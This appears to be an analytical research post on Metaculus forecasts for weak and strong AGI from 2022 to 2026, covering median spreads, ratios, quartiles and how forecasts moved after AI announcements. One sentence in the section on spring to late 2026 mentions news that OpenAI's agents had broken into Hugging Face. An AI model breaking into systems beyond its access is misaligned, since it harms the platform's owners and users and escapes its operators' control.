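Several patterns in the table have more than one possible cause. If both medians move earlier by the same number of years, capability may have jumped, or forecasters who go by the question's title rather than its criteria may have taken a year off both dates. Forecasters who consider each item separately could also produce this shift after news about the Turing test, if they thought it was the last item on both lists. A shrinking spread could result from faster progress, from forecasters who go by the title and shorten every wait by the same proportion, from a robotics result, or from a weak median held in place by its demonstration lag. A steady ratio rules out few of these explanations, since forecasters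 who halve every wait keep the ratio constant whether or not they have read the criteria.

People who answer titles have no obvious reason to move the weak median years earlier after an Atari result while hardly changing the strong one, unless the coverage emphasized the word "weak". If both medians move earlier by a similar number of years, forecasters probably read the result as general progress. New forecasters who join only one of the questions can also produce a one-sided move, so the timing and the number of new forecasters matter as well.

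Edits to the criteria change the event but not the title, so they can help show whether forecasters are answering the title or the criteria. The test is informative only if the edit is likely to change when the question resolves. In Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of the strong question, the exam item no longer sets a minimum for every subject, only the 90% average. But the exam is unlikely to be the last item met, so even forecasters who consider every criterion should hardly react to this edit. Dropping the model car requirement would be a far better test. Forecasters who follow the criteria would then move the strong median earlier, perhaps by years, while those who answer the title would leave it unchanged.

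## Measuring the spread from 2022 to 2026

Checking these predictions requires both medians from the same day, and only about ten such pairs exist between spring 2022 and summer 2026. Most pairs from late 2024 onwards come from archived copies of Metaculus pages, which give exact dates and usually the quartiles. The older pairs come from forum posts and a news article, whose writers mostly rounded to whole years.

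### One pair worked through

The pair from December 2024 has the most exact dates. A copy of Anthony's weak question from 21 December has a median of 11 December 2026. On the strong question, Metaculus displayed 1 January 2032 a day later. Counting from 22 December 2024, the weak date was 719 days away and the strong date 2,566 days away, so

$$\text{spread} = 2566 - 719 = 1847 \text{ days} \approx 5.1 \text{ years}$$

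$$\text{remaining-time ratio} = \frac{2566}{719} \approx 3.6$$

Forecasters placed the strong event 3.6 times as far in the future as the weak one. Starting the count a day earlier or later changes the ratio only in the third decimal place.

It is easy to miscalculate this spread by using medians from different dates. In another copy of the strong question, from 22 February 2025, the Metaculus median is 4 April 2030. Subtracting December's weak median from that date gives a spread of 3.3 years, almost two years less than the true December figure, because the strong median became 21 months earlier in the two months between the copies. Most of that shift had happened by 4 February, when a post on Longterm Wiki gave the strong median as around the middle of 2030.

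### The paired medians

In the table, a median given only as a year counts as the middle of that year, and one given only as a month counts as the middle of that month.

| Reading | Weak median | Strong median | Spread (years) | Ratio | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About March 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | 14.7 | 1.7 | Both from an article a year later |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 | 2045 | 13 | 2.3 | Same day, whole years |
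| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | 12 | 3.1 | Same day, whole years |
| 24 March 2023 | A little over 2 years away | About 10 years away | About 8 | About 4.5 | Same day, very rough |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | 5.8 | 3.0–3.3 | Same article |
| 22 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 1 January 2032 | 5.1 | 3.6 | One day apart |
| February 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 4 April 2030 | 3.5 | 3.1 | **Not the same day** |
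| June 2025 | 3 February 2027 | July 2033 | 6.4 | 4.9 | Same page, month inferred |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 | 3.9 | Same page |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.6 | 3.3 | Same month |
| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3.2 | 3.9 | Same page, latest possible month |

The 20 April 2022 medians come from a comment under Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022), posted in the middle of a steep fall in the forecasts. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported on 12 April that the median for the weak question had moved six years earlier, to 2036. It had dropped to 2033 by 18 April, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), and was 2032 two days later.

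*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the medians for October 2022, and *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) gives those for 24 March 2023. The other 2023 pair comes from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. That article mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the blog Lifeboat reposted the article on 18 July, so it was published between those dates, more likely in spring than summer. It puts the weak median of "about a year ago" at October 2042, which matches the level just before the median fell in April 2022, so the first row of the table uses the article's year-old figures.

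No weak median exactly matches the date of the February 2025 strong median. The closest comes from a copy of Anthony's question with 1,581 forecasters. The question had 1,554 forecasters in December 2024 and 1,663 on 18 July 2025, so if the number grew steadily, it reached 1,581 around the middle of February. The exact day makes little difference because the weak median barely moved that winter and spring. The spread is 3.3 years with December's weak median and 3.2 years with June's.

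The two June 2025 medians appeared in a side panel beside an older Metaculus question, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020). Archived copies of that page exist from June and November 2025, but only the June date fits these medians, because the weak median had moved to October 2027 by late October. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created* gives the same two years, 2027 and 2033, for July 2025.

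The best guess is that the September 2027 and November 2030 medians date from late June or July 2026. One copy of the Metaculus page that lists them together is from October 2026, but a copy from 26 July already has the same weak median and quartiles. The forecast can't be much older than that, because the page also lists the outcome of a question about Italian gas storage on 15 May. The weak question had 682 comments when the page showed this forecast, up from 617 in a copy from 20 June, where Metaculus gives the weak median as June 2028.

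The ratio depends a good deal on the date from which the days are counted, but the spread is always 3.2 years. The two dates are 404 and 1,566 days after 26 July 2026, a ratio of 3.9. The ratio is 3.6 when counted from 20 June and 4.6 when counted from mid-October.

Measured in years, the spread has fluctuated widely. It fell from almost 15 years to under six within about a year. It was down to about three and a half in February 2025, widened to more than six by June, and shrank to just over three by July 2026.

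Most of the change in the spread came from the strong median. Between February and June 2025, it moved 39 months later, while the weak median moved less than four months later. When the spread shrank in summer 2026, the strong median moved 27 months earlier and the weak median about ten.

### Has the ratio been steadier than the spread?

At first sight, the ratio has varied less than the spread. The largest spread in the table is 4.6 times the smallest, while the largest ratio (4.9) is 2.9 times the smallest (1.7). Seven of the nine ratios since October 2022 lie between 3.0 and 3.9. The exceptions are March 2023, when both figures were very rough, and June 2025.

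But part of this steadiness is an artefact of the arithmetic. If $S$ is the spread and $w$ is the time left until the weak median, then

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{w + S}{w} = 1 + \frac{S}{w}$$

The 1 in the ratio is constant, so it reduces the ratio's proportional variation. Subtracting it leaves values from 0.7 to 3.9, the largest more than five times the smallest. By that measure, the ratio varied more than the spread. If we leave out the March 2022 row, whose date is uncertain, the order reverses again: the ratio minus one varies by a factor of three and the spread by a factor of four. Because the result depends so much on that row, the data are weak evidence for which of the two varied more.

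Between April and October 2022, the wait for the weak date fell from about ten years to under six, but the spread hardly changed, falling from 13 years to 12. Over the following months, both the wait and the spread halved, the wait to less than three years. The ratio between the two waits stayed at about 3.1, as it would if forecasters had shortened both in the same proportion.

The record after that is much less informative, because the weak date was always between about 1.6 and 2.0 years away from December 2024 to June 2026. Readings of the weak question alone fit the same pattern. The median on Anthony's question was 2 May 2027 on 18 July 2025, 1.8 years away, and 19 April 2027 on 31 August, 1.6 years away. When $w$ hardly moves, the ratio is little more than the spread in different units, so we can't tell from these eighteen months whether forecasters hold the spread or the ratio constant.

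July 2026 is the exception, because the wait for the weak date had dropped to 1.1 years. The spread shrank as well, which favours a constant ratio. For the six pairs since December 2024, a fixed spread of 4.7 years, their average, has a root-mean-square error of 1.15 years (a measure that counts large misses more heavily). The best fixed ratio, about 3.7, does slightly better, with an error of 1.0 years. Both rules underpredict the June 2025 spread by about two years.

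"Three to four times as far away" is a fair rule of thumb for the period since late 2022, but it isn't a law that forecasters follow, and a move from 3.3 to 3.9 means little.

### The spread at the quartiles

The spread between the two forecast curves depends heavily on the quartile. The next table gives the spread in years at each quartile, with the remaining-time ratio in brackets.

| Reading | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
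|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6 (2.4) | 13 (2.3) | 23 (2.0) |
| December 2024 | 1.9 (3.6) | 5.1 (3.6) | 13.5 (3.8) |
| July 2026 | 1.5 (10.3) | 3.2 (3.9) | 7.0 (3.1) |

In April 2022, for example, the lower quartile was 2026 for the weak question and 2032 for the strong question, a spread of six years. The upper quartiles were 2044 and 2067, a spread of 23 years. In July 2026, the spread was about 18 months at the lower quartile, 38 at the median and 83 at the upper quartile. The spread also increased from the lower quartile to the upper in February 2025 (13, 42 and 107 months) and June 2026 (28, 56 and 111 months).

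One would expect a fan like this from forecasters who don't know how fast AI will improve. In the threshold model, the waits are two and six years, so the spread is four years. Doubling the rate of progress cuts the spread to two years, and halving the rate widens it to eight, but the longer wait is still three times the shorter one.

The December 2024 figures fit that pattern closely. The ratio was 3.6 at the lower quartile, 3.6 at the median and 3.8 at the upper quartile, though the spread was seven times as large at the upper quartile as at the lower. The April 2022 figures fit fairly well, with ratios between 2.0 and 2.4 calculated from heavily rounded dates. The July 2026 figures fit at the median and the upper quartile, but the ratio of 10.3 at the lower quartile is almost meaningless because the weak question's lower quartile was only 59 days away.

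The fan also counts against one version of the headline explanation, in which every forecaster answers the strong question by adding the same fixed number of years to their weak forecast because "weakly" is missing. That would shift the whole curve by the same amount, so the spread would be equal at all three quartiles. In every pair with quartiles, the upper spread is at least 3.8 times the lower one. It is harder to rule out that forecasters multiply the wait by three or four, because this would produce the same fan as careful reasoning about an uncertain rate of progress.

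The curves also don't show what any forecaster expects to happen after an early weak AGI, because Metaculus collects the two forecasts separately and doesn't link a particular weak date to a particular strong date. The July 2026 figures therefore don't show that forecasters would expect a general system 18 months later if a weakly general one appeared in September 2026. Disagreement between forecasters could also produce the whole fan, even if each person is quite sure of their own dates. Those who expect AGI soon may put the two events a year apart, while those who expect it late may put them decades apart.

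Between April 2022 and July 2026, the spread shrank by similar proportions at all three quartiles. It fell to about a quarter of its former size at the lower quartile and the median, and to a little under a third at the upper quartile. In both years, the spread at the upper quartile was about twice the spread at the median, so a single figure such as "three years" was as incomplete in 2026 as "thirteen years" had been in 2022.

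### How much precision the record allows

Eleven pairs in more than four years leave long gaps between readings, the longest from mid-2023 to December 2024. The spread was 5.8 years at the start of that gap and 5.1 at the end, but it could have moved outside that range in between. In the winter that followed, it narrowed by about a year and a half in two months, so other swings of that size could have gone unrecorded.

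Trend lines through such data have a poor record. Commenting on Leong's March 2023 post, Gabe M fitted a straight line to the history of the strong median and found that it was moving about 5.5 years earlier with each calendar year. If that trend continued, the median would meet the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts since the start of 2022 moved 16 years earlier per year and put the meeting point at 31 October 2023. The question was still open after both dates. Another commenter, dsj, objected at the time that the choice of model can decide the conclusion in advance, and that the same data could equally show one steep drop in early 2022 followed by little change.

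Rounding makes the early rows imprecise. The April 2022 medians are whole years, so the spread could have been from 12 to 14 years and the ratio from 2.1 to 2.4. For October 2022, the ratio could have been between 2.8 and 3.5. The problem is worst for March 2023, where Leong's "a little over two years" and "about 10" give a spread of roughly eight years, while The Decoder's dates from the same spring or early summer give less than six. Perhaps the medians moved in between, but most of the difference would disappear if the strong date was eight and a half or nine years away and Leong rounded it up. The Decoder's dates are better to use.

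The ratio also becomes less useful as the weak date approaches, because it rises even if nobody changes a forecast. If both July 2026 medians did not change, the ratio would pass 13 by early June 2027, three months before the weak date. A small revision of the weak median would then change the ratio greatly. Once the weak date is less than a year away, the spread in years is the safer measure, preferably taken at both the median and the upper quartile.

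For the end of 2026, there is a strong median but no matching weak one yet. The strong median, 15 April 2030, dates from November or early December, because the copy it comes from includes Metaculus users citing an item from 10 November. The spread has probably narrowed since July, unless the weak median has moved earlier by at least as much as the strong one, to February 2027 or before. If the time left until the strong median is still 3.0 to 4.9 times the time left until the weak one, as it has been since October 2022, the weak median lies between August 2027 and January 2028, and the spread has fallen to between two and a quarter and two and three-quarter years.

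## Matching changes in the spread to capability news

The spread shrank by almost nine years in the year after spring 2022, and by about a year and a half in five weeks of summer 2026. To find out what forecasters were reacting to, we need to match moves like these with news. We should start from the news, because anyone who looks at the medians first can usually find some announcement that fits. The first step is to record an announcement's date and whether it is general capability news or criterion news, and for criterion news, which list the criterion is on. The second is to read both medians on one day shortly before the announcement and one day shortly after, and compare the two moves with what each explanation predicts. This doesn't fully solve the problem for past episodes, because nobody wrote down the type of news in advance.

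The threshold model allows a more exact comparison. If $w$ and $S$ are the wait for the weak date and the spread before the news, and $w'$ and $S'$ are the same figures afterwards, then

$$k = \frac{S}{S'}, \qquad J = w - k\,w'$$

Here $k$ is how many times faster forecasters now expect AI to improve, and $J$ is how much AI has progressed between the two readings, in years at the old rate. When waits of two and six years become half a year and two and a half years, the spread halves, so $k$ is 2 and $J$ is $2 - 2 \times 0.5$, or one year. If AI has progressed only as expected, $J$ equals the time between the readings. Plausible values of $k$ and $J$ prove little, because two unknowns can fit almost any two changes, but an implausible value is more informative, such as a negative $J$ during a month of good news.

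We also need to know how much a median moves without news. The New Savanna blog post *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022) logs the weak median with times of day. On 19 April 2022, the median moved from November 2032 to 14 June 2032 in under three hours. Between 19 and 22 June, it moved eight weeks in the other direction. The question had a few hundred forecasters then and has about 1,800 now, so the median should be steadier, but a move of a month or two still doesn't need news to explain it.

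### Spring 2022: three general announcements and Gato

Three announcements preceded the April 2022 fall, as Astral Codex Ten noted at the time. OpenAI presented the image generator DALL-E 2, and Google presented the language model PaLM. DeepMind presented Chinchilla, a model and paper which suggested that developers had been training their models inefficiently and could get better results from the same computing power. All three were news about general capabilities, and none involved an Atari game or a robot.

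The weak median moved from October 2042 to 6 February 2032, or ten years and eight months earlier. The strong median moved about twelve years earlier, from mid-2057 to 2045. The threshold model predicts nearly equal moves after a jump in capability, and the formula gives a rate only 10–13% faster. But the formula also gives a jump of nine or ten years. Taken literally, this means forecasters decided within a few weeks that AI was about a decade further along than they had thought. Astral Codex Ten found a change of that size odd, since the new systems didn't seem more important than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E, and there had been four or five equally exciting announcements in the past decade. Forecasters who expected a similar announcement every couple of years should already have allowed for the new systems.

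Factors other than the announcements may have contributed. Early that month Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, published a very pessimistic post on LessWrong, a forum that many Metaculus forecasters read. Astral Codex Ten raised concerns about an information cascade, in which people adopt each other's views without new evidence. Many newcomers also joined the weak question that month. The median had moved this far before, from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021, according to a comment under Leong's April post. The commenter didn't know why, but guessed that it was perhaps because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4.

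The timing is uncertain for the strong question too. The Decoder doesn't give the exact date when the median stood at mid-2057. In a comment on Leong's 2023 post, the pseudonymous writer gwern noticed that the strong median had drifted later throughout 2021, a year of important research results, and seemed to reverse in December, before any of the three announcements. Another commenter, dsj, thought the data too noisy to identify the month. If gwern is right, some of the twelve-year change is unrelated to April's news.

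The criteria alone still don't easily explain the change in the strong question's forecast. An image generator and a language model are little evidence of when a robot will assemble a model Ferrari. Forecasters who estimated a date for each criterion separately and expected the robot task to be completed last should hardly have changed their forecasts. Some may have expected the adversarial Turing test to be passed last. Others may have expected better AI to speed up robotics research, but their reasoning would be close to that described by the threshold model.

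DeepMind's announcement of Gato on 12 May 2022 is a much better test of whether forecasters take the criteria into account. The same network could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Until then, it was doubtful that anyone would build the single system that the weak question requires.

David Johnston, a forecaster on the weak question, described this doubt in a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022). Johnston thought it plausible that combining "wordy things" with game playing would never become an exciting area of research. Gato removed most of that doubt, and Johnston's forecast moved from 2034 to 2026.

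That is the clearest case in the record of a forecaster saying that a question's resolution criteria affected the forecast. Johnston had been estimating the demonstration lag, and shortened it on learning that a developer had tried the combination. Even here, the eight years may not be entirely due to Gato. Johnston's forecast was 2034 when the community's was 2042, which places it before the April fall. Johnston also admitted to deferring "somewhat to the community", whose forecast had since dropped by about ten years.

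Others thought forecasters had overreacted. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI progress, wrote in the same discussion that Metaculus should have updated earlier because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. Jotto999 quotes Yudkowsky mocking people who needed "an obvious whack on the head" to reach conclusions they could have reached before. These are fair criticisms of someone who learned from Gato that AI was more capable than they had thought, but they don't apply to Johnston's main reason, because a forecaster can't tell from published components whether anyone will combine them.

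The evidence for the community as a whole is incomplete because there is no strong median from May or June. In New Savanna's log, the weak median moved three years earlier, from 30 January 2032 on 21 April to 9 January 2029 on 19 June. If Gato had moved only the weak question, the spread would have widened from 13 years to about 16. By 31 October the spread was 12 years, because the strong median was five years earlier than in April and the weak median four. The spread may have widened after Gato and narrowed again by autumn. Gato may also have moved the strong median, since forecasters could reasonably treat its robot arm stacking blocks as a step towards the model car.

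### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Nine days later, the weak median was 30 October 2027, and New Savanna concluded that if the release had moved the forecast at all, it was "not by much". Hadshar had reported the median as 2028 at the end of October. It therefore moved between two and fourteen months earlier over those six weeks, and some of that change may have come before the release.

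Metaculus medians can move faster than that. In nine days of April 2022, the median for the weak AGI question became four to five years earlier. Perhaps regular forecasters already knew what language models could do and learned little from ChatGPT. An anonymous commenter under Leong's 2023 post argued that everyone else needed direct access to tell a working system from hype, because AI news had the same breathless tone as crypto scams. On that view, ChatGPT should have had a large effect, but perhaps only after people had used it for a while.

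The large move came later, around the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. In The Decoder's medians from that spring or early summer, the date for weak AGI was about two and a half years earlier than in October 2022, and the date for strong AGI was almost nine years earlier. In the threshold model, this means AI improving twice as fast, with almost no jump in capability.

The strict criteria explanation again fits the changes poorly. A better chatbot brings the Turing tests closer, but both questions include those tests. If forecasters expected them to be the last criteria met on both lists, the two dates should have moved by similar amounts. If they expected the robot to be last on the strong list, the strong date should have barely moved. The title explanation fits as well as the threshold model, though, if forecasters halved both waits. The window is also more than half a year long, so the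 evidence can't distinguish a reaction to GPT-4 from a delayed reaction to ChatGPT.

### Reasoning models and the slippage of 2025

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and announced a stronger one, o3, on 20 December. There is no pair of medians from the months before o1. The nearest pair, from 21 and 22 December, may already reflect much of the reaction.

The differing figures for the strong median that winter are consistent if the median was falling quickly. Longterm Wiki's *AI Timelines* gives July 2031 for the start of 2025, half a year earlier than the Metaculus median recorded on 22 December and about a year later than the one recorded on 4 February. A straight line between those two readings passes through July 2031 in the first week of January. Longterm Wiki's own source check only partly confirmed the July figure, so it is plausible as a point in the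 decline but too uncertain to use in calculations.

From December to February, the strong date on Metaculus moved 21 months earlier and the weak date only two. Faster progress should shorten both waits by the same proportion, which would have moved the weak date to about the end of July 2026, but it moved only to 14 October. The formula therefore gives the absurd result that AI is improving almost 50% faster but has lost five months of progress.

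A demonstration lag can resolve this if we subtract it from both waits before using the formula. With a lag of about fifteen months, AI has neither gained nor lost ground, and only its rate has changed. We can check that number against spring 2025, when the strong median on Metaculus moved later by 39 months and the weak one by less than four. Without a lag, the formula implies that AI gained nine months of ground in four months while its rate nearly halved. With the same fifteen-month lag, it gained about two months, which is much closer to schedule. A single lag therefore explains both moves reasonably well, but so does the simpler explanation that forecasters revised the strong date and left the weak one alone.

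It is harder to say what news caused the spring slippage. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked prominent forecasters and found that over 2025 the Metaculus community, Kokotajlo and several others moved their dates later, while only one moved earlier. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes the mood behind this, writing that reasoning models had generalised less than people first hoped, users found AI agents too unreliable, and the public saw GPT-5 as a flop even though it was in line with earlier progress.

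But that describes October 2025, and the strong median had already moved later by late June. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August, so GPT-5 didn't cause the strong median's shift in spring. The weak median in Anthony's question moved two weeks earlier between 18 July and 31 August, around the time of the release.

The weak date slipped in autumn, reaching 17 October 2027 by the end of October. Since June it had moved eight and a half months later, while the strong date had moved about a month earlier. The weak date may have moved without any news. In December 2024, forecasters on Anthony's question gave a 25% chance that it would resolve before 10 September 2025. Once that date had passed, the new median should have been at the old curve's 62.5% point, which lies between December 2026 and October 2029, probably somewhat before the midpoint, May 2028. The actual median of October 2027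 is consistent with this estimate. Almost none of the strong question's probability had expired, since its lower quartile in February was October 2026. So the passing of time alone would have moved the weak date and left the strong one roughly in place, as happened between June and October.

### February to March 2026

From late February to mid-March 2026, the two medians moved in opposite directions. The weak question's median moved about seven weeks later, to 11 April 2028. The strong question's median moved earlier, from April 2033 in Longterm Wiki's copy of 26 February to September 2032 on 15 March. In a cached list of questions from about the same time, it was August 2032, eight months earlier than in the February copy.

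General capability news had come just before, on 20 February, when METR, which measures how long a software task AI can complete, updated its results. *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) recorded that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 14.5-hour tasks half of the time, up from 6.6 hours for the previous record holder. That is evidence of both better AI and faster progress, so the weak date should have moved earlier too. The formula instead implies that AI was improving about a fifth faster but had lost almost six months of progress.

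The seven-week shift in the weak question's median is probably noise. That median moved further in three days of June 2022, and it also tends to move later as time passes. The strong question's median moved by eight months, and two separate copies show the same shift to within a month, so it wasn't an error on one page. It may have been a real reaction to METR's results, but by June the strong median on Metaculus was back at February 2033, six months later than in March.

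In the same period, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the weak question's four criteria as met by AI, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). In his tally of 14 February, he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with a Turing test of Loebner standard, leaving only the Atari game.

The tally is looser than the question because it combines results from three different models, whereas the question requires a single system. It also doesn't address the limit on SAT exams in the training data, and Blockchain.News added that the quality of independent confirmation varied. A similar claim appeared in April 2022, when a commenter under Leong's post described the four tasks as "already almost solved".

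If forecasters agreed with Mollick, the weak date would depend only on the game, the single-system requirement and the demonstration lag, and no longer on better chatbots. This could explain why the weak median did not move to an earlier date after METR's results. The tally included no new capability, so forecasters who knew the criteria had no reason to react to it. Those who answer the title might have reacted to a headline about GPT-4.5 nearing "weakly general AI". The weak median did not move earlier in the following weeks, which is slight evidence against the idea that forecasters answer the title, though we don't know how many of them saw the post.

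### Spring to late 2026

Wiblin traces the change of mood in 2026 to Claude Opus 4.5, which convinced many programmers in December 2025 that they could leave substantial projects to an AI agent. In FutureSearch's group, everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. But from late October 2025 to June 2026, the Metaculus median for the weak question moved eight months later, and the median for the strong question moved only four months earlier.

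One reason may be that most of the news was about software engineering, which is not among the weak criteria and is probably one of the easier items on the strong list. Forecasters applying the criteria carefully would then be right to ignore the news. But soon afterwards, between about 20 June and 26 July, the weak median on Metaculus moved almost ten months earlier and the strong median moved 27 months earlier, without any clear change in the kind of news.

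Wiblin's review of the evidence was recorded on 3 July, in the middle of this period. It covers the growth of AI companies' revenue, METR's results, Anthropic's powerful Mythos model and an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. According to Anthropic, Claude was also writing 80% of the company's code. This is general capability news, with an emphasis on software and mathematics, and none of it is about robots. News that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came later in July. No single announcement stands out as the cause of the change in the spread.

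Anthropic's models also finished two Pokémon games in May and June, the second in about 50 hours of play. Someone forecasting the Atari item, *Montezuma's Revenge*, could have taken this as a sign that it was close, though the games are different. The weak question gained 65 comments between the two Metaculus pages, against 16 on the strong one, so something about it had attracted attention. But the spread shrank, and if games were the main reason, it should have widened, because the weak date would have moved more than the strong one.

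Measured from the date of each reading, the wait on the weak question fell by 45% to the median and 43% to the upper quartile. On the strong question, it fell by 39% to the lower quartile, 36% to the median and 32% to the upper quartile. Forecasts on both questions therefore shortened in roughly the same proportion, even though only one question's list includes a robot. In the threshold model, these changes correspond to AI that is three and a half months ahead of schedule and improving 46% faster. That is plausible for a crowd that had hardly reacted to half a year of news, but equally plausible for people who think "AGI" is a third closer than they used to and haven't reread either list.

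By November or early December, the strong median had moved earlier again, by almost seven months. In between, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported on 3 September that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles. This is general capability news with some bearing on games. We have no weak median from the same weeks, so we can't tell whether the spread changed as we would expect from either type of news.

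### Classifying the episodes

| Period | Main news | Weak date | Strong date | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | PaLM, DALL-E 2, Chinchilla (general) | 10.7 years earlier | 12 years earlier | One capability or title |
| May–June 2022 | Gato (criterion) | 3 years earlier | Unknown | Undecided; one clear case of criterion pricing |
| October 2022 to spring 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 (general) | 2.5 years earlier | 8.7 years earlier | One capability or title |
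| December 2024 to February 2025 | Reasoning models (general) | 2 months earlier | 21 months earlier | One capability with a lag, or title |
| February–October 2025 | No clearly dated news | 12 months later | 38 months later | Undecided; partly the passing of time |
| February–March 2026 | METR's results (general) | 7 weeks later | 8 months earlier | Undecided; probably noise |
| June–July 2026 | Software and mathematics (general) | 10 months earlier | 27 months earlier | One capability or title |
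| Autumn 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 (general) | Unknown | 7 months earlier | Undecided |

In four of the eight episodes, the evidence doesn't show whether forecasters were predicting when the criteria would be met or something broader. In the other four, news with no direct connection to robots moved the strong date by anywhere from almost two years to twelve years, so most of the influential forecasters probably weren't estimating each criterion separately. But none of the eight episodes shows whether forecasters had a considered view of AI's overall capability or were responding to the words "general AI" in the title.

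Gato came closest to a decisive test, because it addressed a specific doubt about the weak question. A median for the strong question from the second half of May 2022 would show whether the crowd reacted as Johnston did.

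## Cross-checks from questions about the gap and about single criteria

We can test how forecasters treat the criteria without waiting for another announcement like Gato. Metaculus also has gap questions, about how many months will pass between two AI milestones, and component questions, about single criteria. If forecasters reason from the criteria, their answers to these questions should be consistent with the weak and strong medians.

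### From weak AGI to superintelligence

Question 9062 comes closest to asking for the spread itself. casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked how long after the first weakly general AI the first superintelligent one will arrive. The starting event is defined as in the weak question. Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, quotes the definition of the superintelligent AI as one that can do any task humans could do in 2021, at least as well as the best humans in the field. The examples include professional sport, serving food, psychotherapy and science worthy of a Nobel Prize. The AI may take up to seven days to learn a task.

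This is a far higher standard than the strong question sets. An AI that can beat professional footballers and make Nobel-level discoveries could surely also pass exams and put together a model Ferrari. So superintelligence should not arrive before strong AGI, and in every possible future

$$T_{\text{super}} - T_{\text{weak}} \ge T_{\text{strong}} - T_{\text{weak}}$$

There are two small loopholes. The strong question requires a single unified system, but the superintelligence may design specialised sub-agents for different tasks. The strong question also resolves only after a public demonstration or statement, while 9062 depends on when the superintelligence is "created". Neither loophole seems likely to make more than a few months' difference.

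The table sets the gap medians beside the spread on the nearest available date.

| Reading of the gap question | Gap median (months) | Spread (months) | Gap as a share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 42.6 | 69–96 (spring 2023) | 44–62% |
| Between spring 2023 and summer 2024 | 25.8 | 57 | 45% |
| November 2024 | 42.2 | 61 (December) | 69% |
| July 2025 | 29.9 | 77 (June) | 39% |
| Late October 2025 | 32.8 | 68 | 48% |
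| July 2026 | 28.1 | 38 | 74% |

The gap should be at least as long as the spread, but it is shorter in every row. The November 2024 comparison is the loosest after March 2023, because the weak median listed beside the question by casens was 2 October 2027, ten months later than in the December pair.

In a comment on Leong's March 2023 post, Christopher King pointed out that a gap of 42.6 months didn't fit with forecasts of weak AGI in about two years and AGI in about ten. Another commenter attributed the mismatch to different criteria, and King replied that the criteria still make the gap at least as long as the difference between the two forecasts. He was right about the direction, since a harder endpoint should lengthen the gap.

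*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a post on LessWrong, later compared the 57-month gap found by subtraction with the 25.82 months forecast on the gap question. Its author thought that the gap question and the strong question defined strong AI in the same way. But the definition Grilo quotes for the gap question is harder to meet, so the mismatch is worse than the post suggests.

The post probably dates from between spring 2023 and summer 2024. Its medians, 14 April 2026 and 26 January 2031, are close to The Decoder's from spring or early summer 2023. By mid-September 2024 the weak median had moved to 13 April 2028, according to the list of similar questions beside Haifisch's *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?*. No later reading is as early as April 2026. The post therefore adds a spread of 4.8 years to the longest period with no other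 readings.

### Why the medians need not subtract

The best reply in the LessWrong discussion was that the median of a difference need not equal the difference between the medians, even if the same people answer all three questions and each is consistent. Suppose a forecaster considers three cases equally likely.

| | Weak AGI (years from now) | Strong AGI (years from now) | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
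| Case A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Case B | 3 | 13 | 10 |
| Case C | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| **Median** | **3** | **11** | **1** |

The medians are eight years apart, but the median gap is one year because strong AGI follows within a year in two of the three cases. The difference between the averages, however, equals the average gap. The average dates are about 4.7 and 8.7 years away, and the average gap is four years.

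The example depends on the cases falling in a different order for the two dates, since case B has the middle weak date but the latest strong date. If forecasters are unsure only about how fast AI will improve, the order is the same for both dates and the median gap equals the difference between the medians. In the threshold model's example, a doubled, expected or halved rate gives gaps of two, four or eight years, so the median gap equals the four-year spread.

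We can combine the published curves to see how much of the real discrepancy the reply can explain. In July 2026 the middle half of the gap forecast on Metaculus ran from 8.45 to 117 months. We assume that the length of the gap is independent of when weak AGI arrives. If we fill in both curves between their quartiles and add a random gap to a random weak date, the median date for superintelligence is around the end of 2031. That is about a year after the strong median, so a 28-month gap and a 38-month spread are compatible. The very long gaps in the upper half of the curve make the combined date later without affecting the median gap.

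The October 2025 forecasts barely pass this check. The same rough calculation puts superintelligence around the middle of 2033, and the median for the strong AGI question was June 2033. That leaves almost no time between an AI that can assemble a model car and one that outperforms the best human at everything.

The reply fails if an early weak AGI also means a short gap, as it does in the threshold model when forecasters are unsure only about the rate of progress. The medians then add up, so superintelligence would come 28 months after September 2027, in January 2030, ten months before the strong median. On the October 2025 forecasts it would come in July 2030, almost three years before the strong median. So the reply about medians cannot excuse the short gap if uncertainty about the rate is the whole explanation for the fan of spreads at the quartiles.

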